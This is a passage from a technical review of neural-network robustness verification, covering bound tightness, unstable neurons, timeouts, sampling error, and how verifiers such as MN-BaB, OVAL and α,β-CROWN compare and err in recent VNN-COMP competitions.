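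Without training for it, tightness is low. For two randomly initialised linear layers with 500 neurons between them, the expected value is about 0.056, and it falls exponentially with depth. For deep linear networks, Mao and colleagues proved, under conditions on how the weights affect the two radii, that a small gradient step on the extra loss from the perturbation cannot lower tightness. They then measured it in ReLU networks with four layers, trained on CIFAR-10:

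| Training method | Tightness, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.001 | not measured | 0.007 | not measured |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 62.0% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 57.7% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 51.3% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

IBP-R is adversarial training with a weak penalty based on interval bounds. Its certified accuracy comes from an earlier paper that used a different verifier, so it is only roughly comparable with the other rows.

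At a test radius of 8/255, SABR's tightness is almost as high as that of IBP training, which helps explain why the choice of verifier matters so little at that radius. Mao and colleagues found that SABR's tightness depends mainly on the absolute size of its box, $\lambda\epsilon$. With the settings Müller and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10, the box radius increases 28-fold, from 0.2/255 at a test radius of 2/255 to 5.6/255 at 8/255.

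In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues compared tightness with certified accuracy across training methods, using MN-BaB as the verifier. At the small radii, 0.1 for handwritten digits and 2/255 for CIFAR-10, networks with higher certified accuracy always had lower tightness, and the best networks had tightness close to zero. At the larger radii, 0.3 and 8/255, the two had no clear relation, and networks with similar tightness could have quite different certified accuracy.

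At small radii, the relationship between tightness and certified accuracy depends on the verifier. Interval bounds reverse MN-BaB's ranking of the six CIFAR-10 networks, so under interval bounds, higher tightness would go with higher certified accuracy.

### Varying λ within one method

Comparisons between training methods can't isolate the effect of the interval loss, because the methods differ in other ways. Müller and colleagues first clearly demonstrated this effect in 2022 by varying only SABR's $\lambda$, from 0.0125 to 1. They tested each network with interval bounds, DeepPoly (which is equivalent to CROWN) and MN-BaB on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

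At $\lambda = 1$, where SABR becomes IBP training, the three verifiers gave similar scores. As $\lambda$ decreased, ordinary and adversarial accuracy rose, but the three certified scores moved apart:

- The interval score dropped quickly, even though training still used interval bounds.
- The DeepPoly score fell more slowly, but did not benefit from the more accurate networks.
- The MN-BaB score first rose, then fell once the boxes became too small.

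The best $\lambda$ therefore depends on the verifier. The same trends appeared at 2/255 and 8/255 and were stronger in a narrower network. Müller and colleagues suggest that the extra accuracy may rely on interactions between neurons that only MN-BaB captures, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

De Palma found a similar effect when he trained networks to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained network and varied the weight on that imitation. At 2/255, raising the weight steadily increased ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy rose and then fell, and it peaked at a lower weight with CROWN and interval bounds than with branch and bound.

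### Unstable neurons and the size of the search

Low tightness explains why interval bounds fail on these networks, but CROWN can recover the cancellations that intervals miss. If the verifier can prove that every neuron is stable over the perturbation set, the network is linear there and CROWN's bound is exact, even when tightness is low. The remaining difficulty comes from neurons that are unstable or that the verifier cannot prove stable.

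Counting the truly unstable neurons is itself intractable, so in CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues estimated the number from both sides. They ran each network on 50 random perturbations of an image and counted the neurons that changed state. This gives a lower bound, because other perturbations might switch more neurons. Interval limits give an upper bound, because they can make a stable neuron look unstable. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the results were:

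| Training method | Unstable neurons, lower bound | Unstable neurons, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97% | 1.26% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16% | 1.69% |
| TAPS | 1.00% | 1.68% |
| STAPS | 1.32% | 2.64% |
| SABR | 1.37% | 2.82% |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53% | 3.42% |

For the MTL-IBP network, more than half of the neurons that look unstable under interval bounds may actually be stable. A verifier with tighter intermediate bounds does not need to relax those neurons, which could partly explain why full CROWN scores much higher than CROWN-IBP on networks of this kind.

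The number of unstable neurons alone does not determine the interval score. The CROWN-IBP-trained and TAPS networks have almost the same upper bound, but interval bounds certify far more images for the CROWN-IBP-trained network.

Adversarial training leaves far more neurons unstable than SABR or IBP training does. Using interval bounds at a radius of 2/255, Müller and colleagues counted 65.5% of neurons as unstable after adversarial training, 3.67% after SABR and 1.18% after IBP. Loose bounds may account for much of the 65.5%. When Mao and colleagues sampled perturbations of handwritten digits at a radius of 0.1, an adversarially trained network had only about three times as many unstable neurons as an IBP-trained one. But a verifier must treat a neuron as unstable until it can prove otherwise, so loose bounds still make verification harder.

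A CNN7 for CIFAR-10 has about 230,000 ReLU neurons, so the percentages correspond to roughly 2,200 to 2,900 unstable neurons for IBP training, 3,500 to 7,900 for MTL-IBP and 150,000 for adversarial training. Even 2,200 are far too many to split completely, because each one doubles the worst-case number of cases (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025).

Branch and bound therefore has to settle most cases early. A modest number of splits may be enough to remove the total error from the chords of a few thousand unstable neurons, but when there are 150,000, each split probably removes only a tiny part of the error, and the search runs out of time.

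A network with no unstable neurons would be easy to verify, but it would be linear over each perturbation set, which would limit how sharply its predictions could change near an image. Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network has more unstable neurons than their IBP-trained one, and its ordinary accuracy is 11 points higher. A small number of unstable neurons seems to allow this higher accuracy while keeping the search manageable, although comparing trained networks cannot establish that the extra unstable neurons cause the gain.

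### Which of these effects are causal?

The $\lambda$ experiment is good evidence that weaker interval training widens the gap between verifiers. The experiments by De Palma and colleagues that vary MTL-IBP's $\alpha$ support this at 2/255. But changing $\lambda$ or $\alpha$ also changes tightness, the number of unstable neurons and the margins, so these experiments can't show which of these changes widens the gap.

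How closely a training loss approximates the true worst-case loss is not enough to explain why the newer methods succeed. De Palma and colleagues compared the two losses on 100 held-out CIFAR-10 images, using 15 seconds of branch and bound per margin to estimate the worst-case loss. The settings with the most accurate training loss did not necessarily perform best. The best settings overestimated the branch-and-bound loss at 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255.

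The link between tightness and certified accuracy in CTBENCH is only a correlation across training methods. A 2023 experiment by Mao and colleagues on network width gives some further evidence. When they made the hidden layers of fully connected, IBP-trained digit networks four times as wide, tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803, while certified accuracy rose from 67.71% to 79.89%. Higher certified accuracy can therefore go with lower tightness even when the training method stays the same. But the wider network also had more capacity, so the lower tightness may not have caused the improvement.

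The evidence on unstable neurons is more direct. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Xiao and colleagues, who added a penalty for unstable neurons to adversarial training. The penalty reduced the number of unstable neurons and made exact verification considerably faster.

*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) uses another penalty with the same aim. It pushes the slope of each chord away from ½ and towards 0 or 1, the slopes of an inactive and an active neuron. The new method certified more images than an older method that used Xiao and colleagues' penalty, but the two methods also differ in other ways. Both penalties change the network's weights and can affect its margins, so the improvements may not come entirely from fewer unstable neurons.

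## How do timeouts, hardware and test-set size affect the score?

A longer timeout or a faster GPU can raise a network's certified accuracy, while testing on fewer images makes the score less precise. For CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, several percent of the test images can remain undecided after 1,000 seconds each. Testing on 1,000 images instead of 10,000 gives the score a random error of about 1.5 points. Both effects are much smaller than the 60-point gaps between verifiers but larger than many of the differences between recent training methods.

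### Why a time limit makes a complete verifier incomplete

A complete verifier needs some finite time $t_i$ to settle image $i$. With a timeout of $T$, it certifies only the robust images that it can settle in time, so on $n$ test images the score is

$$C(T) = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\,i : \text{the network is robust at image } i \text{ and } t_i \le T\,\}\bigr|.$$

As the timeout $T$ grows, certified accuracy $C(T)$ rises to true robust accuracy, but no practical timeout guarantees a verdict on every image. A robust image whose verification time $t_i$ exceeds $T$ is left undecided, as it would be with an incomplete verifier whose bounds are too loose. The verdict also depends on the hardware, because an image that takes 990 seconds on one machine may time out on a slightly slower one.

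Extra time also has diminishing returns. If a proof needs every branch split to depth $d$, the tree has $2^d$ final cases, so ten times as much time allows only $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ more levels of splits. Real search trees are uneven, so this is only a rough guide, but it explains why a verifier may settle few additional images with a much longer timeout.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) plots the share of properties settled against the time allowed. On a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, Reluplex, an older complete verifier, settled 79.26% of the properties within two hours each, while a branch-and-bound method settled 98.40% within one hour. Both would reach 100% with unlimited time, so the gap is due only to the time limits.

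### What the undecided images leave open

Certified and adversarial accuracy bracket true robust accuracy, and the distance between them is the share of undecided images. These are the brackets for four of the CIFAR-10 networks that Mao and colleagues verified at 2/255, with a timeout of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Training method | Certified accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Undecided images out of 10,000 |
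|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.99% | 56.10% | 11 |
| SABR | 63.61% | 65.56% | 195 |
| STAPS | 64.21% | 66.09% | 188 |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41% | 67.69% | 328 |

The IBP-trained network is clearly the least robust of the four. The brackets for the other three all overlap between 64.41% and 65.56%, so those networks could have the same true robust accuracy.

Some orders are more likely than others despite the overlap. MTL-IBP has 6,441 certified images, while STAPS can reach at most 6,609 and SABR at most 6,556. If MTL-IBP is robust on more than 168 of its 328 undecided images, it is the most robust of the three, however many of the other networks' undecided images are robust. It also stays first if the same fraction of undecided images is robust for each network. SABR could overtake it only if a much smaller fraction of MTL-IBP's undecided images were robust than of SABR's. That is possible, but nobody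 has determined whether those images are robust.

At 8/255 the brackets between certified and adversarial accuracy are narrower, at most 0.77 points wide. They still overlap for every method except CROWN-IBP training, because the scores are so close. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP's bracket runs from 27.73% to 28.49% and no other method can exceed 22.57%, so the undecided images cannot change which network ranks first.

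For adversarially trained networks, the brackets are too wide to be useful. Mao and colleagues list certified accuracy as "≈0" in every setting, but each entry is based on only the first ten test images, none of which the verifier certified within 1,000 seconds. If a network's certified accuracy were 26%, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of ten random images would be certified, so ten failures alone cannot establish a value near zero. De Palma's test of a similar network is stronger evidence of a value near zero, since the verifier certified only 6 of 500 images.

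The sample is small because verification takes so long. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one of the adversarially trained networks kept 72.41% accuracy under attack, which leaves 7,241 images to verify. If the verifier ran for the full 1,000 seconds on each, the evaluation would take 84 days on one GPU. Without that evaluation, the network's true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between zero and 72.41%, so it may be more robust than all the certified-trained networks or less robust than any of them.

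### What a shorter timeout loses

Kaulen and colleagues tested how much of their 1,000-second timeout they needed. For each training method, they compared the trade-off front between ordinary and certified accuracy at several timeouts. On CIFAR-10, 100 seconds per image gave nearly the same fronts as 1,000 seconds, while Tiny ImageNet needed 250 seconds. Longer timeouts still raised certified accuracy, but mostly moved each front as a whole without changing which networks were on it. They conclude that short timeouts are enough to find good training settings, but that published scores need long ones.

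| Training method and dataset | Hours at 1,000 seconds | Hours at the shorter timeout | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | 1,311 | 208 (100 seconds) | 6.3-fold |
| SABR, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | 1,585 | 227 (100 seconds) | 7.0-fold |
| MTL-IBP, Tiny ImageNet | 208 | 119 (250 seconds) | 1.7-fold |
| SABR, Tiny ImageNet | 888 | 445 (250 seconds) | 2.0-fold |

The paper describes the reduction in CIFAR-10 running time as more than tenfold, but by its reported hours the reduction is six- to sevenfold. Cutting the timeout from 1,000 to 100 seconds cannot reduce the total more than tenfold, because it makes no run more than ten times shorter and doesn't shorten runs that already finish within 100 seconds.

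The total running times also limit how much the shorter timeout can have changed the score. The MTL-IBP figures cover ten networks with 10,000 images each, or 100,000 runs. If the shorter timeout changes only the time at which a run stops, each run longer than 100 seconds saves at most 900 seconds, so saving 1,104 hours requires at least 4,400 such runs. Each of them still uses 100 seconds of the remaining 208 hours, so there can be at most 7,500. Between 4.4% and 7.5% of the runs therefore lasted longer than 100 seconds. The same calculation for SABR gives 4.9% to 7.4%.

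Raising the timeout from 100 to 1,000 seconds can thus have added at most about 7.5 points to certified accuracy, averaged over each method's networks. Some of the long runs almost certainly ended in a counterexample or a timeout, which would make the real gain smaller.

This is good evidence for using short timeouts to choose between settings of one method, but weaker evidence for using them to compare methods, because a short timeout lowers a method's certified accuracy more if more of its images are slow to verify. The study also compares the fronts by eye in plots, without a rank correlation or a count of the networks that changed places. It used 100 seconds on an H100, one of the fastest GPUs in these experiments, so a slower GPU might need several hundred.

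### Verification time by training method

The training method has a large effect on how long verification takes. Kaulen and colleagues report these average times per image for CNN7, with a timeout of 1,000 seconds:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 7.4 s | 13.7 s | 16.3 s |
| CROWN-IBP | 27.1 s | 9.1 s | 15.1 s |
| SABR | 52.0 s | 15.5 s | 45.7 s |
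| MTL-IBP | 47.4 s | 11.7 s | 37.4 s |

At 2/255, verifying all 10,000 test images takes about 21 hours for an average IBP-trained network and 132 hours for an average MTL-IBP network. But at 8/255, IBP-trained networks take slightly longer than MTL-IBP networks. This fits the earlier finding that the newer methods come close to IBP training at the larger radius.

These averages are a poor guide to the time a typical image takes, since a few very slow images can account for most of the total. They do give an upper bound on the number of timeouts. If 1% of images time out at 1,000 seconds, those images alone add 10 seconds to the average. At 2/255, therefore, at most 0.7% of images timed out for the IBP-trained networks and at most 4.7% for the MTL-IBP networks.

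Individual networks can be much harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN could not settle 2,994 of 60,000 images for six MTL-IBP networks. At 1,000 seconds each, those images took 832 hours of computation. Earlier, *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) reported timeout rates of 5.70% and 12.55% for one branching rule on two CIFAR-10 networks.

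The averages can also come from very few networks. For handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, Kaulen and colleagues used a timeout of 300 seconds and measured an average of 55.0 seconds per image for MTL-IBP and 4.8 for SABR. The MTL-IBP average covers just two networks, so it is weak evidence that MTL-IBP is generally slower in this setting.

### Why equal seconds are unequal budgets

Branch and bound makes progress by bounding cases, so its real budget is the number of cases it can bound before the timeout. A GPU that bounds five times as many cases per second does as much in 200 seconds as a slower one does in 1,000. Mao and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues both allowed 1,000 seconds per image, but they used different GPUs:

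| Experiments | GPU | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, digits and CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | RTX 2080 Ti | 11 GB |
| Mao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and Tiny ImageNet | L4 | 24 GB |
| Kaulen and colleagues | H100 | 80 GB or more |

The speedup from using an H100 instead of an L4 depends on whether memory or arithmetic is the bottleneck, which varies with the network and the verifier. The H100 moves data to and from its memory about eleven times as fast as the L4, but it does ordinary 32-bit arithmetic only about twice as fast.

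The factor cannot be calculated from published running times either. Verifying Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network took about 27 seconds per image on the L4, less than the other group's 47-second average on the much faster H100. The two groups used different verifiers and trained their networks with different settings, so the times do not reflect the hardware alone.

Mao and colleagues used the same GPU for every training method within each dataset and radius, so hardware does not bias their rankings there. Hardware matters when comparing their scores with another paper's, or their timeout rates across datasets and radii.

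GPU memory also limits how many cases the verifier can process at once. Kaulen and colleagues used the largest batch that fit in memory. On CIFAR-10, they processed 1,024 cases at a time for the standard CNN7 and 512 for a wide version with twice as many filters. On Tiny ImageNet, where the images have four times as many pixels, the batch was only 16. This may be one reason Tiny ImageNet needed a longer timeout.

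A wider network has fewer cases per batch and also needs more work per case. Doubling the filters in two neighbouring convolutional layers roughly quadruples the multiplications in the second, which then has twice as many filters, each with twice as many inputs. Kaulen and colleagues warn that the short 300-second timeout in an experiment on network size may have favoured smaller networks.

Timeouts can affect comparisons between networks, as with the six that Ladner and colleagues describe. At 2/255, the wide CNN7 has more than twice as many timeouts as the standard one. On Tiny ImageNet, the timeout rate is 4.01% for the wide network and 2.36% for the standard one, although the wide network already has the higher certified accuracy, 28.35% against 27.81%. At 8/255 the two timeout rates are almost equal, at 1.32% and 1.34%, so the wide network does not always time out more often. A longer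 timeout could change the gap in certified accuracy between the two networks at the smaller radii.

Verifier settings also affect how much the verifier can do in a given time. De Palma allowed 600 seconds per image, down from 1,800 in earlier work. For adversarially trained networks on Tiny ImageNet and a reduced version of ImageNet, he replaced the optimised inner-layer bounds at the start of the search with looser CROWN bounds. This made the verifier more effective, possibly because it left more time for splitting.

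A timeout per image also has to cover every rival class. Tiny ImageNet has 199 rivals per image, so a 1,000-second timeout would leave about 5 seconds for each if a verifier handled them separately and fast bounds ruled out none. De Palma combined the margins into one problem and, on the two larger datasets, first removed the rivals that interval bounds or CROWN had ruled out.

The annual verification competition equalises hardware by price rather than speed. Teams choose among three cloud machines of similar price, two with a GPU and one with 64 processor cores. The organisers also measure each tool's startup time, which ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds in 2026, and adjust the timeouts for it. Startup time hardly matters when the limit is 1,000 seconds, but one benchmark allows only 20 seconds, and without the adjustment the slowest tool would spend more than half of that starting up.

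### How precise is a score from 1,000 images?

Many experiments save time by testing only the first 1,000 images, or even the first 100. If the images are a random sample and the verifier certifies a share $p$ of all such images, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At $p = 0.64$, close to the best certified accuracies at 2/255, this gives:

| Test images | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
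|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 points | ±9.4 points |
| 500 | 2.1 points | ±4.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | ±3.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | ±0.9 points |

Testing ten times as many images reduces the sampling error only about threefold. Even the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images leaves an error of half a percentage point when used to predict the score on new images of the same kind. Testing all 10,000 leaves no sampling error if the score is meant to describe only those images.

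Undecided images cause a different kind of uncertainty, which testing more images does not reduce. MTL-IBP's bracket would still be about 3.3 points wide on average with 1,000 images. Only more computation per image, a better verifier or a better attack can narrow it.

Comparing two networks on the same images is more precise than the table suggests, because networks tend to fail on the same ones. Mao and colleagues found 4,311 images certified for all six certified-trained CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 and 2,350 certified for none. If the failures were independent, those numbers would be about 507 and 35. Any two of the networks can therefore differ only on the remaining 3,339 images, so the standard error of the difference between their scores is at most about 0.6 points on the full test set and 1.8 points on 1,000 images.

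A test set of 1,000 images would be enough to detect MTL-IBP's 8.4-point lead over IBP training, but not its 0.8-point lead over SABR, which might be unreliable even with 10,000 images. The exact sampling error depends on how many images the verifier certifies for one network but not the other, and papers rarely report that number.

Certified accuracy also varies with the random seed used in training. Kaulen and colleagues treat a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw across three training seeds. This threshold is lenient, because if two methods had the same average score and each had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds, single runs of the two would differ by more than 0.5 points almost half the time.

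The formula also assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the network. Kaulen and colleagues note that tuning on the test set is common in certified training, and they tuned on it themselves in their main experiments to match earlier work. When they tuned on a fifth of the training images, every resulting front at 2/255 was worse on the test set. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. If holding out those images left less data for training, that could also explain part of the drop.

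## Do complete verifiers agree with one another?

MN-BaB and OVAL give certified accuracies that differ by only about 0.05 points on CIFAR-10 networks trained for certification, but leading tools have differed by almost 19 points on networks that are harder to verify. Verifiers also sometimes give wrong results, and a false proof can raise certified accuracy above a network's true robust accuracy.

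### MN-BaB and OVAL on the same 10,000 images

Most recent certified-training papers measured certified accuracy with one of these two tools, as Kaulen and colleagues note, so their agreement matters for much of the literature. Mao and colleagues ran both on the full CIFAR-10 test set and compared the results with what they would expect if the tools failed independently:

| | 2/255 | Expected if independent | 8/255 | Expected if independent |
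|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both certify | 6,436 | 4,151 | 3,537 | 1,254 |
| Exactly one certifies | 15 | 4,585 | 9 | 4,575 |
| Neither certifies | 3,549 | 1,264 | 6,454 | 4,171 |

Among the benchmark's certified-trained networks, only the MTL-IBP ones match these counts. At 2/255, MN-BaB certified 6,441 images, so it alone certified 5 of the 15 disputed images and OVAL alone certified the other 10. Certified accuracy is therefore 64.41% with MN-BaB, 64.46% with OVAL, and 64.51% if a proof from either counts. At 8/255, the corresponding figures are 35.41%, 35.42% and 35.46%. All these differences are smaller than the variation between training seeds. Mao and colleagues judged the gain from combining the tools too small to justify the extra running time and used only MN-BaB in their main experiments.

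The comparison with independent failures makes the agreement look more surprising than it is, because no sound verifier can certify an image that the network misclassifies or that has a counterexample. At 2/255, this rules out at least 3,231 images. Among the other 6,769, MN-BaB failed on 328 and OVAL on 323. Both failed on 318, whereas independent failures would overlap on about 16. OVAL therefore certifies only about 3% of the images that MN-BaB leaves undecided.

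One likely reason is that the difficulty depends mostly on the image and the network. If the true margin is close to zero, a bound must be almost exact before it turns positive, and both tools tighten their bounds by splitting ReLUs and optimising multipliers on a GPU. As with a longer timeout, somewhat better bounds or a faster search may certify only a few more images. Some of the 318 may also have counterexamples that no attack has found, and then both tools are right not to certify them.

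Mao and colleagues conclude that certification algorithms have reached "a certain level of maturity" and are converging. The data support this for two similar tools on one architecture, one dataset and apparently one training method, but don't show that a verifier built differently would fail on the same images.

### Larger differences on harder networks

A comparison from 2022 gives a very different picture. Ferrari and colleagues tested MN-BaB against OVAL, β-CROWN and ERAN, a tool that combines PRIMA's joint constraints with a partial exact encoding of the network. The two MN-BaB columns differ in the branching rule, and both use the cost adjustment. Networks A and B are the residual networks from the earlier MN-BaB experiment, and network C is like A with one more residual block. All scores are percentages:

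| Network and radius | ERAN | OVAL | β-CROWN | MN-BaB, BaBSR | MN-BaB, ACS | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ConvSmall, 0.12 | 73.2 | 69.8 | 71.6 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 |
| Digits, ConvBig, 0.30 | 78.6 | – | 77.7 | 78.3 | 77.2 | 78.6 |
| Digits, ConvSuper, 0.18 | 0.5 | – | – | 19.2 | 17.6 | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall, 2/255 | 47.2 | 46.2 | 46.3 | 46.1 | 45.8 | 48.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig, 2/255 | 48.2 | 50.6 | 50.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 | 55.0 |
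| CIFAR-10, A, 1/255 | 45 | – | 52 | 48 | 55 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, B, 1/255 | 66 | – | 67 | 65 | 67 | 71 |
| CIFAR-10, C, 1/255 | 11 | – | 18 | 19 | 23 | 70 |

On ConvSuper, ERAN certified 5 of the first 1,000 test images and MN-BaB certified 192, while up to 373 could be robust. But ERAN came first on three of the smaller networks, and on the two smaller digit networks it reached the upper bound, so it settled every image. Its exact encoding works very well until the network becomes too large.

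Two sound verifiers can disagree only on images that at least one of them leaves undecided. The smaller digit networks have few such images. On network C, even the best tool leaves 47 of 100 images undecided, so a new technique could decide far more images there than on the smaller networks.

The dashes mark verifiers that could not produce a usable result, so we can infer little about their bounds from them. Ferrari and colleagues found no settings for OVAL or β-CROWN that avoided running out of memory on ConvSuper. OVAL also did not support residual networks, and errors spoiled its run on the other large digit network. The comparison is also uneven in places, because the β-CROWN scores for the smaller networks come from Wang and colleagues' own paper instead of a new run, and the residual networks' scores again cover only 100 images each.

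### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The annual verification competition provides more recent evidence, although neither MN-BaB nor OVAL entered in 2025 or 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked α,β-CROWN first and NeuralSAT second among seven tools. That year's α,β-CROWN added Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of the search that cannot contain a counterexample and uses the splits to tighten the inner-layer limits. Its developers reported that it cut both problem size and running time by more than half when proving the stability of neural controllers. Those problems have few inputs, so the saving may not carry over to image classifiers.

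α,β-CROWN also won in 2026. The results that Ladner and colleagues give for three image benchmarks show how many instances the tools proved:

| Tool | MTL-IBP networks, 60 instances | CIFAR-100, 200 instances | Tiny ImageNet, 200 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 127 | 139 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 125 | 139 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 104 | 100 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 88 | 75 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 0 | 0 |

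SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It still found 11 counterexamples for the MTL-IBP networks, as many as the two leading tools. Vibecheck came second overall with 3,108 instances solved, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN. Its two developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

The first column shows far more disagreement than Mao and colleagues found on similar networks, mainly because of how the organisers chose the images. For each of six networks, they picked two instances that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two it had settled in 10 to 100 seconds, three it had settled in 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three on which it had timed out. Most images in a full test set are easy, so proving 27 of these instances instead of 22 might correspond to a small difference in certified accuracy.

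The way the instances were selected also complicates the ranking. α,β-CROWN had already settled 42 of the 60 instances, which favours it, but it had already failed on the other 18, while its rivals had not yet done so. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmarks and removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. The two leaders each verified 139 images on Tiny ImageNet, but not necessarily the same ones.

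### How much the settings matter

Changing a verifier's settings can affect certified accuracy as much as changing the verifier. On network A, MN-BaB certified 48% with one branching rule and 55% with the other, while β-CROWN certified 52%, so which tool is better there depends on MN-BaB's branching rule. The ACS rule was better on four of the eight networks, and the BaBSR rule was better on the other four, including ConvSuper.

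The size of the effect also depends on the tool. In tests of Marabou and α,β-CROWN, Davis and colleagues report that deeper lookahead when branching increased the number of solved instances by up to 57%. On the image classifiers described earlier, the same idea helped α,β-CROWN solve only two more of the 1,072 instances.

Competition teams choose their own settings, often separately for each benchmark, so the results reflect the developers' skill at tuning as well as the algorithms. NeuralSAT's team says it does no such tuning, which may put it at a disadvantage. Ladner and colleagues name less tuning as one aim for future competitions. They also call current verifiers complex to configure, and cite a 2026 paper by Kaulen and Hoos on configuring α,β-CROWN automatically. Researchers who run the tool with its standard settings may therefore get fewer proofs than its competition record suggests.

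### What a false proof does to the score

So far, every disagreement could be a matter of one tool running out of time. But if a verifier wrongly declares $F$ of $n$ test images robust, certified accuracy is no longer a lower bound, and the guarantee weakens to

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} + \frac{F}{n}.$$

A faulty verifier can inflate certified accuracy most on networks that sound verifiers can hardly certify, which is also where a new verifier's results would seem most impressive. Suppose a faulty verifier reports a proof for every image on which an earlier attack found no misclassification. For the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, certified accuracy would be 67.69% instead of 64.41%, an error of at most 3.28 points. For an adversarially trained network of this kind, the same fault could produce a score of 72.41%.

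A vision-transformer benchmark in the 2026 competition shows how hard such a result can be to judge. ACT declared all 200 instances robust, while α,β-CROWN proved 123, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. ACT received the top score because no other tool had a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had already removed almost every image for which a strong attack could find one, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

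ACT's result could be a real advance on this architecture, but there is reason for doubt. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved only 35 instances, compared with α,β-CROWN's 127. On a benchmark of distorted digits, six tools each proved 64 of 72 instances and found counterexamples for the other 8. ACT also proved 64, but it received penalties on 7 of the 8 instances with counterexamples. The penalties could be for false proofs or invalid counterexamples, and the published totals don't distinguish the two.

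### Rounding errors

A correct algorithm can still give a false proof if it doesn't account for rounding errors. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged, so adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. A verifier does millions of additions, and rounding can turn a slightly negative bound into a positive one. To be safe, it has to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU.

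The network itself has the same problem. A GPU and a CPU may add the same numbers in a different order, so they can assign different classes to an image whose margin is almost zero. A proof that assumes exact real arithmetic does not guarantee which class a particular machine will output.

This also makes counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance in the constraints, and Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. In 2026, the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the allowed set and ran the network on it with fixed software. If the output missed the condition for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but its answer could not overturn another tool's proof. A false proof can therefore go unpenalised if the only known counterexamples fall within this margin.

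### Which tools returned faulty results

Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition had at least one faulty result in the main track. The counts combine wrong verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples:

| Tool | Faulty results | Instances solved | Where most of the faults occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 | Text classification |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 | Text classification (86) |
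| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 | Text classification (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 | Networks that encode logic puzzles (14) |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | Distorted digits (7) |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 | Image generation (2) |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 | Networks that encode logic puzzles (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | Planted counterexamples (1) |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, Bright, NNV and N2v had no faults. Agate's developer attributes many of its faults to a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples it reported. Such a bug would not have inflated a certified accuracy score.

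NeuralSAT's faults are harder to dismiss. On the text benchmark, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. NeuralSAT correctly proved 390, so at most 28 of its 86 faults can be on instances where the property holds. At least 58 must be on instances with a real counterexample, where it either claimed a false proof or reported a counterexample that failed the check. If the organisers had counted these faults and the eight on planted counterexamples as unsolved, NeuralSAT would have finished third, ahead of PyRAT.

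SobolBox samples and optimises over inputs, and it can report that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still credited it with nine proofs on the image-generation benchmark, one more than any other tool, because nobody had a counterexample for the ninth.

### Tests with known answers

Comparing tools can't reveal a false proof if none of them finds the counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with 206 planted counterexamples. It trains networks to misclassify particular inputs but to classify most others correctly and robustly, which makes the planted inputs hard for an attack to find. If the attack at the start of a verification run found them, the code that constructs proofs would never run, and the test could not reveal its bugs. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

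The 2026 competition used a new version with 60 instances, some with planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and had one faulty result, Vibecheck found 39 with no faulty results, and NeuralSAT found 13 with eight faulty results. PyRAT found only 7 but also had no faulty results, since a timeout does not count as one.

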